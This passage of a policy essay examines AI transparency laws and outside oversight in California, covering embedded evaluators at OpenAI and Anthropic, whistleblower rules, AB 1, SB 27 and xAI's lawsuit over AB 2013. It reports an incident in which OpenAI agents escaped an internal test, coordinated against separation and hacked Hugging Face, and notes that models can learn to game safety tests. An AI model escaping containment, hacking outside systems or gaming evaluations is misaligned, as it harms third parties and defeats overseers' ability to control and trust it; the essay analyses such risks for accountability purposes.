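At OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's arrangement to contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers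 worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff must ask for any further access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, though Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce also may not publish results about internal-only models, which is probably the most serious restriction because nobody else can test those models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, so someone with authority over the company will at least read those results.

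Apollo Research faces a different restriction. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, if an engineer mentioned that the monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo could publish this only after OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential condition of the work.

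OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A short delay gives engineers time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. But after a four-month assessment and a long delay, the published findings might describe a model that the company had already replaced.

Anthropic's terms are more generous, but redaction can still leave the public with little evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks after the October announcement. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. In the assessment of four companies that spring, redactions had made little difference to METR's conclusions. Readers of the November assessment have to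 trust METR on much of what they previously had to trust Anthropic on. That is an improvement if METR is competent and independent, but readers still can't check those claims themselves.

### The METR and Redwood inquiry

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

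The inquiry covered 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, before that period. At the company's request, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

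The investigators could therefore explain a great deal about the agents, including how roughly 700 of them coordinated when OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but much less about the people responsible for the agents. In Bovens's terms, the company is the actor that owes an account, and the questions left out were about its conduct. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the investigators "did a good job" but hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures.

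Three people could not have answered every question in six days, and a narrow report within weeks may be more useful than a complete one a year later. But the investigators knew what else to ask. In July METR had published an outline of the questions a thorough outside investigation should answer and the access it might need. OpenAI could decline some of those questions because the investigators were there with its permission. An official with the power to demand records would not have had to accept those limits.

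### Protection for independent researchers

Researchers who study public models without a company's invitation have more freedom to choose their questions, but less protection. The company's terms of service may forbid attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, which safety tests often involve. The company can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. In the United States, a researcher may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A federal court held in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that academics would not commit a crime under that Act by breaking job sites' terms of service to test for discrimination, but the sites could still close the academics' accounts.

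Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows agreed rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw to the company before publishing it. Under a technical safe harbour, the company also promises not to suspend the accounts of such researchers. Because anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher, they suggest letting a trusted outside body, such as a university, vet applicants, or giving suspended users a fair appeal.

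These promises would place little burden on a company, and they could bring in many more testers than the few at Anthropic or OpenAI. But they only protect researchers' use of the access they already have. Someone with an ordinary account could still only send queries, and only to models the company has released. Researchers studying hiring software would often have even less access, because only the employer sees the scores it gives applicants.

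### Protection for employees

Employees may already know which test the company skipped, without needing a research agreement. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation and bars developers from using contracts to stop them from making protected reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns, give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue, and if the employee wins, a court can order the company to pay their legal fees.

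An employee's job determines whether the rule against retaliation protects them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A safety evaluator who finds a falsified test result is probably covered, but a product engineer who sees the same result may not be.

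The rule also limits whom an employee can tell, and its list of recipients doesn't mention journalists or embedded assessors. So an employee who told a visiting METR evaluator about the falsified result might get no protection from SB 53, even if that evaluator was best placed to check the story. A narrow list reduces the risk of trade secrets leaking, but adding assessors who have signed confidentiality agreements would increase that risk only a little.

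### Who chooses the examiner

The main objection to embedded assessors is that the companies choose them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would generally disqualify someone who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

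METR's reviews are some evidence against the charge of softness, since METR said publicly in May that Anthropic hadn't supported its conclusion. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

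None of this resolves the point about authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor over an unfavorable report, but Anthropic can end METR's access.

California's AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would address this by having the state assign the evaluators. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly audits by third parties. AB 1 would instead place evaluators inside the largest developers. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it would also:

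- require developers to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, as well as before release;
- widen incident reporting to cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026;
- cut the usual reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, and to one hour when lives are at imminent risk;
- let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, including orders to disclose information about an incident;
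- strengthen protection for whistleblowers.

AB 1's strictest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. SB 53 uses revenue instead, so AB 1 could reach a well-funded laboratory that sells very little. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *RTFB* that AB 1 lowers the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the current figure, and that California's Department of Justice is formally sponsoring it.

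AB 1 is still far from becoming law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that a draft federal law would override state laws on AI model development for three years and could conflict with some of California's proposals. If AB 1 passes, the state may also struggle to find examiners. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that few organisations can do this work. State appointment would stop a company from dismissing a critical examiner, but the examiner might still work in the same building as the company's staff.

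### Cost and missing standards

Outside checking is expensive, but it seems modest compared with what the largest developers spend. If an embedded team of six cost $3 million a year, it would take 3% of research spending at a company just above AB 1's threshold, and a much smaller share at the leading laboratories. METR, whose funding gives a sense of the whole field's scale, announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months for investigations, risk assessments and much else. Philanthropy can pay for a pilot, but a permanent system would need public money or a levy on developers, preferably one that companies couldn't withhold from an examiner who criticized them.

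Giving outsiders access to a company's secrets also creates a security risk, because each of them is another person a thief can target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

The lack of standards is a harder problem. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature because the field has no comparable rules. Companies don't make standardised claims that an examiner could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on a safety test because its training taught it to game such tests. Cotra has direct experience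 of this work, as one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face incident. METR had also been cautious about the term "auditing", stating in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything.

Cotra's objection is much stronger against certifying that a model is safe than against checking that a company kept its word. An examiner with access to the logs could already establish whether engineers ran a promised test and whether the published result matches their records. Those checks would resolve most of ARI's complaint about SB 53. But competent examiners may disagree about whether the test was a good one.

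Some standards are starting to appear. Transluce will describe the conditions it works under using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' working conditions. In September 2026 Newsom signed legislation setting up California's register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The 2025 version of the bill, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), also set minimum standards for audits under state law. Neither AEF-1 nor the register provides an agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that examiners need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

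Cotra's own remedy is to make more of the evidence public, so that other researchers can dispute it and work out better methods. Heavy redaction is also a problem for this reason, because when METR publishes a conclusion about Anthropic without most of the supporting evidence, researchers elsewhere can't repeat the analysis or learn how to improve on it.

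## The case that disclosure is the wrong remedy

Publishing more evidence would help researchers improve their tests, but it wouldn't oblige a developer to act on the results. ARI points out that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk, even if the company finds a substantial one in a model that people are already using. The company would have to act only if it had committed to doing so in its own safety framework. Some critics see this as the basic fault of disclosure laws, since a legislature that wants safer models could require them. Other critics started in fields unrelated to AI, and two of them reached their conclusions by studying mortgage forms and consent to surgery.

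### Seeing a system without understanding or controlling it

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) disputes two assumptions that supporters of disclosure often make: that people who can see a system can learn how it works, and that people who know how it works can control it. It lists ten limits of transparency, most of which concern understanding, time, the audience or power.

When Google's photo app labelled Black people as "gorillas", engineers with complete access to the system could not say exactly where the fault lay. Today's language models present the same difficulty. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, anyone can inspect them, but nobody can reliably predict by reading them how the model will answer a dangerous question. Ananny and Crawford add that people come to understand complex systems by experimenting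 with them, which supports giving people access to the systems more than it supports requiring longer reports.

A disclosure also describes a system at only one moment. A company might publish a system card in March, connect the model to users' email in April and change its instructions in May. SB 53 requires a new report only when the developer substantially modifies the model, so a series of small changes could leave the published description badly out of date.

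Even an up-to-date document is useful only if readers have the time and skill to interpret it, and a company can take advantage when they don't. Ananny and Crawford describe organisations that release so much material that nobody finds the damaging part. A vendor of hiring software could respond to an applicant's request for her records with thousands of pages of logs, withholding nothing but leaving her no better off.

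Ananny and Crawford's point about power is the hardest to answer. Exposure works by shaming a company or driving away its customers, so it does little to a company that can withstand both. Their example is data brokers, which trade in personal information and have so far survived calls for openness. Hiring software may be similar. An employer that uses it to sort thousands of applications might keep using it even if its published error rate were poor, particularly since much of the harm from errors falls on rejected applicants.

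Much of this argument is directed at proposals to open up the algorithm, while SB 53 mostly covers what the company did. A lawyer doesn't have to understand a neural network to see that engineers skipped a promised test. Ananny and Crawford also want outsiders to look "across" a system, at the people and institutions around the software as well as the code. For a hiring tool, this would include who sets the cut-off score and what recruiters do with the ranking, which is more information than most disclosure laws require.

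### Notices that nobody uses

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) argues that lawmakers have tried disclosure for decades and that it has rarely worked. The two law professors searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred disclosure requirements, on subjects from payday loans to dog breeding. They also surveyed the research on such requirements and concluded that the rules generally fail to improve people's decisions.

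They think the method itself is flawed because it depends on many people each doing something difficult. Legislators must work out in advance what someone will need to know, companies must interpret the rule and gather the facts, and that person must then read, understand and use them. The rules are also meant to protect people who lack expertise, who are the least able to use complicated facts.

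Better drafting doesn't solve this. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), an essay by the same authors in The Regulatory Review, describes a mortgage form that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau redesigned and tested. The form did well in experiments, but a borrower completing a real mortgage receives at least 50 forms, which together can easily exceed a hundred pages. Each lawmaker who adds a notice uses up a little of the public's attention, and no agency has the authority to reduce the total.

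Notices about AI would add to the many disclosures people already receive. Someone who applies for ten jobs might receive ten notices about software that ranks applicants, along with ten privacy policies, and would probably click through them all without reading. Even if she read them, she would have little choice if most employers in her field used similar software.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is narrower than its title suggests, however. They define mandated disclosure as a standard package of information for a person who has a decision to make, and they don't deny that information can help people decide. California's Office of Emergency Services is in a different position from a borrower at a closing, because it receives reports on internal use from a small number of large developers and the state can pay specialists to read them.

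Ben-Shahar and Schneider say that reliable intermediaries are a substitute for mandated disclosure and don't need it. That may be true of a magazine that can buy a toaster and test it, but research groups such as METR and Apollo Research can examine an unreleased model only when the company gives them access.

### Why legislators keep choosing it

Disclosure may be popular despite its poor record because it is easy to adopt. *AI regulation has its own alignment problem* (2024), by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, compares disclosure with registration, licensing and auditing. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by Shen, Liu and colleagues, summarises its argument that disclosure rules may be feasible and inexpensive to adopt without giving consumers any protection they can act on. A legislature can pass such a rule without deciding how safe a model must be or hiring people who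 can assess its safety.

Few people oppose disclosure, also. *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability* (Meehan, 2023) describes a Senate hearing in May 2023 at which the committee's chairman called for transparency, as did an IBM executive and Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of the industry. Meehan argues that transparency appeals to governments because they can leave the public and the market to punish bad companies. Large companies may benefit too, since smaller competitors find it harder to pay for compliance.

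The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute argues, according to Shen and colleagues, that "transparency-washing" serves large technology companies by giving the illusion of substantive change. On this view a disclosure law can be worse than useless, because a legislator who has voted for one can claim to have dealt with the problem.

SB 53 gives this charge some support. The office of Senator Wiener, who wrote the law, said it codified safety practices that several developers had already adopted voluntarily. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions and that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied. A company that already published a safety framework could comply at first by changing very little.

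But writing a promise into law changes something if the company would later have broken it. Support from people in the industry doesn't prove that a law does nothing, either. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both AB 1 and SB 27, a December 2026 California bill that would restrict how developers do research.

### Gaps of specification, enforcement and impact

Shen and colleagues group these complaints under three gaps. Their examples come from laws on training data, mainly the EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of the datasets they use.

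A rule has a specification gap when the information it requires cannot achieve the rule's purpose. For example, AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their datasets contain personal information. A woman who wants to know whether a developer used her photographs would need some way to search the dataset, but none of the current policies that Shen and colleagues examined requires developers to provide one.

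Disclosure laws have an enforcement gap when nobody ensures that companies disclose what they should, or that their disclosures are true. AB 2013, for example, doesn't assign enforcement to any particular agency. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books may also invite a lawsuit that costs far more than the penalty for saying nothing.

The impact gap remains even when a disclosure is useful and accurate. If every good language model learned from much the same copy of the web, a customer who disapproves has no alternative, and the developer has little reason to change. Here Shen and colleagues draw on Ben-Shahar and Schneider but reach a milder conclusion. They want each rule to have one clear purpose, a standard format, an agency with the resources to enforce it, and intermediaries who can interpret the results.

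Their moderation is less surprising given that some of them also designed California's policy of starting with disclosure. Rishi Bommasani, the California Report's lead author, also helped write *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. He and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the report, both helped write the 2024 article on regulation's "alignment problem".

### Duties, liability, licences and limits

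Critics who want something stronger than disclosure have four main options, and each would require someone to learn a good deal about the developer.

| Remedy | What the developer must do | What someone must find out to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duty | Keep a model off the market if it poses an unreasonable risk | The model's test results, and how well its safeguards work |
| Liability | Pay for harm that a model causes | What went wrong, and what precautions the company took |
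| Licensing | Get official permission before training or releasing a model | Enough about the model to decide the application |
| Limits on development | Slow or stop certain kinds of research | How the company uses its computers, and which models its researchers use |

SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, relied on a safety duty that would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. Suppose tests showed that a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards failed once in every 20 attempts. Under SB 53, a large developer must summarise that assessment and may then release the model if its framework allows, whereas SB 1047 would have barred the release if the risk was unreasonable.

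A judge might have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant in SB 1047, and engineers could not have been sure of the answer beforehand. The judge would also have needed a much more detailed account of the test results that SB 53 makes developers summarise. SB 1047 therefore paired its duty with yearly audits and a board to oversee frontier models.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* mentions those provisions and rates SB 53 against ten principles on a four-level scale. The law gets the top rating on none. It is rated "partial" for security, transparency and cooperation, "vague" for safety, accountability and three others, and "absent" for explainability and data handling. The analysis concludes that SB 53 offers only "disclosure of intentions", while the principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

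SB 53's low ratings partly reflect its purpose. The law is about catastrophic risk, but it loses marks for omitting rules on the origin of training data, which AB 2013 already covers. Calling it "disclosure of intentions" is also a little unfair, because it requires large developers to carry out the intentions they publish. The analysis's point about safety, that SB 53 never prohibits a release, is more persuasive.

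It also says that California's political process rejected SB 1047's stronger provisions, but that is true only of the last stage, the governor's veto. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024), and the full legislature later approved an amended version. Governor Newsom then vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost regardless of how people would use them. Lawmakers may prefer disclosure because it is easy to pass, but in this case they also passed a bill that was harder to pass.

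Supporters of liability could make more of the fact that plaintiffs can use a court's power to demand internal documents. A lawsuit can therefore extract information that a company would never publish, which is how the tobacco companies' research came out. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that California is suing OpenAI, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor its models during the testing that led to the Hugging Face hack. The bills introduced in December 2026 also include one on developers' liability.

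But a lawsuit usually follows the harm. Although compensation is a reasonable remedy for a company whose server was hacked, it is a poor one for a catastrophe that kills thousands of people and bankrupts the developer. Plaintiffs must also know enough to sue, and rejected applicants are unlikely to do so if they never learn that software ranked them.

### SB 27's limits on research

State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. The bill is mainly meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. It would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research over the previous 12 months and trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

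*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill's two main controls, both due to start on 1 April 2027. One caps the share of computing power that a developer may devote to frontier research. The other requires a developer to wait a set period after last changing a model before using that model to automate its own research. The bill leaves the percentage and the waiting period blank for now. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could also impose other limits on the rate of progress or require companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety.

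Of December's bills, only SB 11, which Mowshowitz describes as an outright moratorium, is further from a pure disclosure law than SB 27. Yet SB 27 depends heavily on disclosure. Developers would have to publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities and their use of computing power, along with surveys of how much AI speeds up their employees' work. Without these figures, the state could not tell whether a company had exceeded the cap. Only the company's own records would show whether its researchers had started using a new model too early.

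Newsweek reports that the figures on computing power would be independently verified, but according to Lifland and colleagues, verification would not become compulsory until 1 October 2028. For the first 18 months, the regulator would therefore have to rely on what the companies reported, with no power to audit them. Developers could also choose how to count their operations. If the cap were 50%, a company whose research took 55% of its computing power by one method and 48% by another could report the lower figure. The bill would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, or a percentage of worldwide revenue if that is higher, but fines would do little to deter violations that nobody can prove.

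Lifland and colleagues make these criticisms even though they support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. They also worry about a loophole that better information wouldn't close. The cap and the waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a company might be able to avoid both by doing its research with smaller models.

### Blaming disclosure for what happens afterwards

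In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) think that critics expect too much of disclosure. They use Bovens's account of accountability, in which disclosure belongs only to the beginning of the process. They argue that if a regulator ignores a damning report, the regulator has failed and the state needs a better one. They name Ananny and Crawford as critics who fault transparency for failing to govern algorithms, which it could never do alone.

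They also see a danger in dismissing disclosure as inadequate. A company can offer its own explanations in place of original records, and nobody outside can check them. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities used an algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and many wrongly accused families fell into severe financial trouble. Officials told people who challenged it that they could not access the algorithm's inputs. More disclosure might not have saved those families, but without the inputs they could hardly begin to contest the accusations.

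The reply is a good answer to the claim that disclosure is useless, but a less convincing defence of passing a disclosure law and stopping there. If every disappointing result is blamed on some later stage, no evidence could count against disclosure. Legislatures also have limited time, and a reporting rule that nobody has the staff or authority to follow up is a poor use of it, even if the rule is a necessary first phase of something better.

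Most critics and supporters of AI disclosure laws could accept this. Meehan wants a funded agency, independent audits and fines for companies and their leaders. The California Report calls for outside verification and incident reporting. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are the exception, because they say that a disclosure rule that doesn't work doesn't necessarily need a replacement. But they were writing about consumer notices, and they may well be right about many of those.

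Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn that disclosure laws drive out better regulation, while supporters expect them to make it easier to pass. California's recent experience favours the supporters so far. Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1 as revisions to SB 53, which gave her existing definitions and reporting duties to build on. White reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27, wants to build on existing laws as officials discover further risks through enforcement. Mowshowitz gives more of the credit to events, and says he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier.

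Legislators have not yet voted on either bill. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's warning would look much stronger if legislators removed the state-appointed evaluators and emergency orders from AB 1 and kept only its reporting rules. Legislators in California and New York removed compulsory outside evaluation from their bills in 2025.

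## The case against forced disclosure: trade secrets, free speech, security and cost

Legislators often keep reporting rules when they drop the stricter parts of a bill, but some companies object to those rules too. On 29 December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's company behind the chatbot Grok, sued California over AB 2013, the law on training data, three days before it took effect. xAI objects that its rivals would read the disclosures closely and profit from them, which is nearly the opposite of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's view that hardly anyone uses what companies disclose.

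### What AB 2013 requires

Governor Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the law applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California, even if the system is free. It covers developers of any size and systems released since 1 January 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on its own website before releasing a system or a substantial update.

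The summary must cover 12 topics. Developers must name the sources or owners of their datasets and explain how the data serves the system's purpose. They must give the number and types of data points, though they may estimate the size of a dataset that keeps changing, and say when they collected and first used the data. They must disclose whether they bought or licensed the data, whether copyright or similar rights protect any of it, and whether it includes personal information or aggregated consumer information. They must also describe any cleaning of the data and the reason for it, and say whether they used synthetic data, meaning data generated by software. The law exempts systems that serve only security, aircraft operation or national defence.

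The legislature didn't specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be, as Sokhansanj points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law* (2026). Much of xAI's lawsuit depends on this question. OpenAI and Anthropic posted fairly general summaries without suing, and xAI posted its own the day after it sued.

### Training data as a trade secret

A developer's choice of data, and how it cleans that data, may explain much of why its model is better than another. Suppose a developer found that an obscure archive of engineering manuals greatly improved its model. A rival who saw the archive's name in a public summary could license it the following week, without running the failed experiments that came first. In its complaint, xAI calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General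 Over Training Data Law* (2025). If xAI published its secrets and later won the case, the court could not undo the disclosure.

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without fair compensation, and Sokhansanj notes that the Supreme Court has recognised trade secrets as property. Whether forced publication counts as a taking depends on how much confidentiality the owner could reasonably expect when it developed the information. xAI has a decent argument about its earliest models, because Musk launched the company in 2023, before California had passed the law. The argument is weaker for any model xAI has trained since September 2024, because by then the company could know what the state would require.

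On 4 March 2026, federal district judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. PPC Land (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had written mostly about the industry in general. The company hadn't alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". A company in this position has to describe a secret to protect it, though courts can receive such evidence under seal.

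xAI's own summary doesn't help its case either, since the company described it as revealing no trade secrets. xAI replies that full compliance would require more. Sokhansanj thinks that the claim would lose much of its force if the attorney general accepted summaries as general as OpenAI's, because xAI would then have to show that the same level of detail cost it something that its competitors didn't lose.

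California's lawyers argue that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. This is a good defence, but accepting more general summaries makes the law less informative as well as easier to defend.

Drug makers have brought a similar claim against Oregon. A 2018 state law makes them report costs, revenues and prices to the state, which publishes the information unless it is a trade secret, and may publish even a trade secret if the public interest requires it. A district judge held that publication under that exception would be a taking. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed that decision in August 2025 in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi*, the law blog Inverse Condemnation reports. Oregon had not published any trade secrets by then. The majority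 did not think that drug makers could expect absolute protection for trade secrets in Oregon.

AI developers may have a better claim than the drug makers did. Among other questions, the drug makers have asked the Supreme Court whether companies in "highly regulated" industries always lack a reasonable expectation that their secrets are safe, according to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*. Few people would have called generative AI highly regulated in 2023. The Court has not agreed to hear the case, but in June 2026 it asked for the federal government's views (Scherer, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*, 2026).

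### How US courts test compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and it protects companies as well as individuals. Applying it at full strength to every compelled statement could invalidate requirements for food labels and drug warnings, so judges use three tests of varying strictness. The choice of test often decides the case.

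| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | The law compels commercial speech that is purely factual and uncontroversial | The rule is reasonably related to a substantial interest, and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
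| Strict scrutiny | The law dictates the content of speech that isn't commercial | The rule serves a compelling interest, and no less restrictive rule would do |

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure. Strict scrutiny is the most demanding test, and few laws survive it.

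Much therefore depends on what counts as commercial speech. Courts usually define it as speech that does no more than propose a sale, which describes an advertisement much better than a mandatory report. xAI relies on that definition. But the Ninth Circuit has also treated some statements as commercial because they tell people about an actual or potential transaction, such as product warnings in shops. In the Oregon case, it held that the drug-price reports were commercial speech and that the rules on internal pricing information survived intermediate scrutiny, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. One of the three judges, Carlos Bea, would have applied strict scrutiny to the part about pricing strategy and struck it down.

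### Judge Bernal's ruling on speech and vagueness

xAI wanted strict scrutiny for AB 2013, and Judge Bernal agreed that a law compelling a company to address the public directly would generally get it, unless the speech was commercial. He thought that it probably was, because the summaries help people to choose between one company's model and another's. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. xAI argued that no consumer could usefully evaluate a model from facts about its training data, which he found hard to believe. But he had too little evidence to decide whether California was demanding more than it needed.

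xAI's other line of attack was that the state really wanted to influence what chatbots say. It pointed to a passage about datasets full of "implicit and explicit biases". Bernal noted that the passage came from a labour federation that had lobbied for the bill, and that nothing in the statute tried to control a model's answers. On appeal, though, California has argued that the summaries help people to assess where a system's biases might come from, which gives xAI something to work with.

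Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports California, replies in a brief that bias in this sense is a technical fault. For example, a model that predicts traffic from weekday data alone will be wrong about Sundays. That is a fair point, but people also argue about political bias in chatbots, and a court may not be able to separate the two meanings.

xAI also claimed that the law was too vague to follow, since it doesn't define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of topics isn't exhaustive. Bernal observed that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. An open-ended list can still give fair warning, he held, and questions such as how the law treats systems licensed from other companies could wait until someone actually faced them.

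Bernal concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning on free speech, but he refused an injunction because that requires a likelihood of winning. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses how little this settled. xAI had asked for emergency relief while the case continued, and Bernal's refusal was not a ruling that AB 2013 was constitutional.

### Why X Corp. won

Another Musk company, X Corp., had already beaten California in a case that looks similar. AB 587, passed in 2022, required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they moderate content. They had to say whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and how many posts they had flagged in each category. Companies that filed misleading reports could be fined up to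 $15,000 per violation per day.

A district judge had upheld these reports under *Zauderer*, reasoning that a company only had to describe policies it already had. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California called the law a transparency measure, and Judge Milan Smith responded, "transparency into what?" He wrote that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech, but that its opinions about them were a different kind of speech. A company that says whether posts about election fraud count as misinformation is taking a position in a political argument, even if it has already written that position down.

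Strict scrutiny therefore applied, and California didn't argue that the reports could survive it. Smith suggested that a company could tell consumers whether it moderated certain categories without having to define them in a public report. The court did not decide whether California could enforce the other parts of the law, such as the duty to describe generally how a platform enforces its rules.

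Smith also worried about where the state's argument would lead. If anything that might influence a customer were commercial speech, a state could make a company publish its managers' political affiliations, since some customers would care about those.

After *X Corp.*, the safest AI disclosures appear to be dates, quantities and licences, which a developer can supply without expressing a view. A law requiring developers to report how their chatbots define and handle "hate speech" or "misinformation" would closely resemble AB 587 and would probably fail. AB 2013 mostly requires the safer kind of disclosure, but it also requires developers to explain why they cleaned their data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology considers this uncontroversial, which is true when a developer removes duplicates. But a developer that filters out text it considers racist or propagandistic could, in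 explaining why, reveal the kind of opinion that *X Corp.* protects.

SB 53 is harder to classify because a safety framework mixes facts with judgments about which dangers are serious, and most of it concerns mass casualties rather than anything a customer is buying. A court might therefore hesitate to call the framework commercial speech. But preventing mass deaths is a much stronger reason to compel speech than helping people choose a chatbot, so SB 53 might survive a test that AB 2013 would fail.

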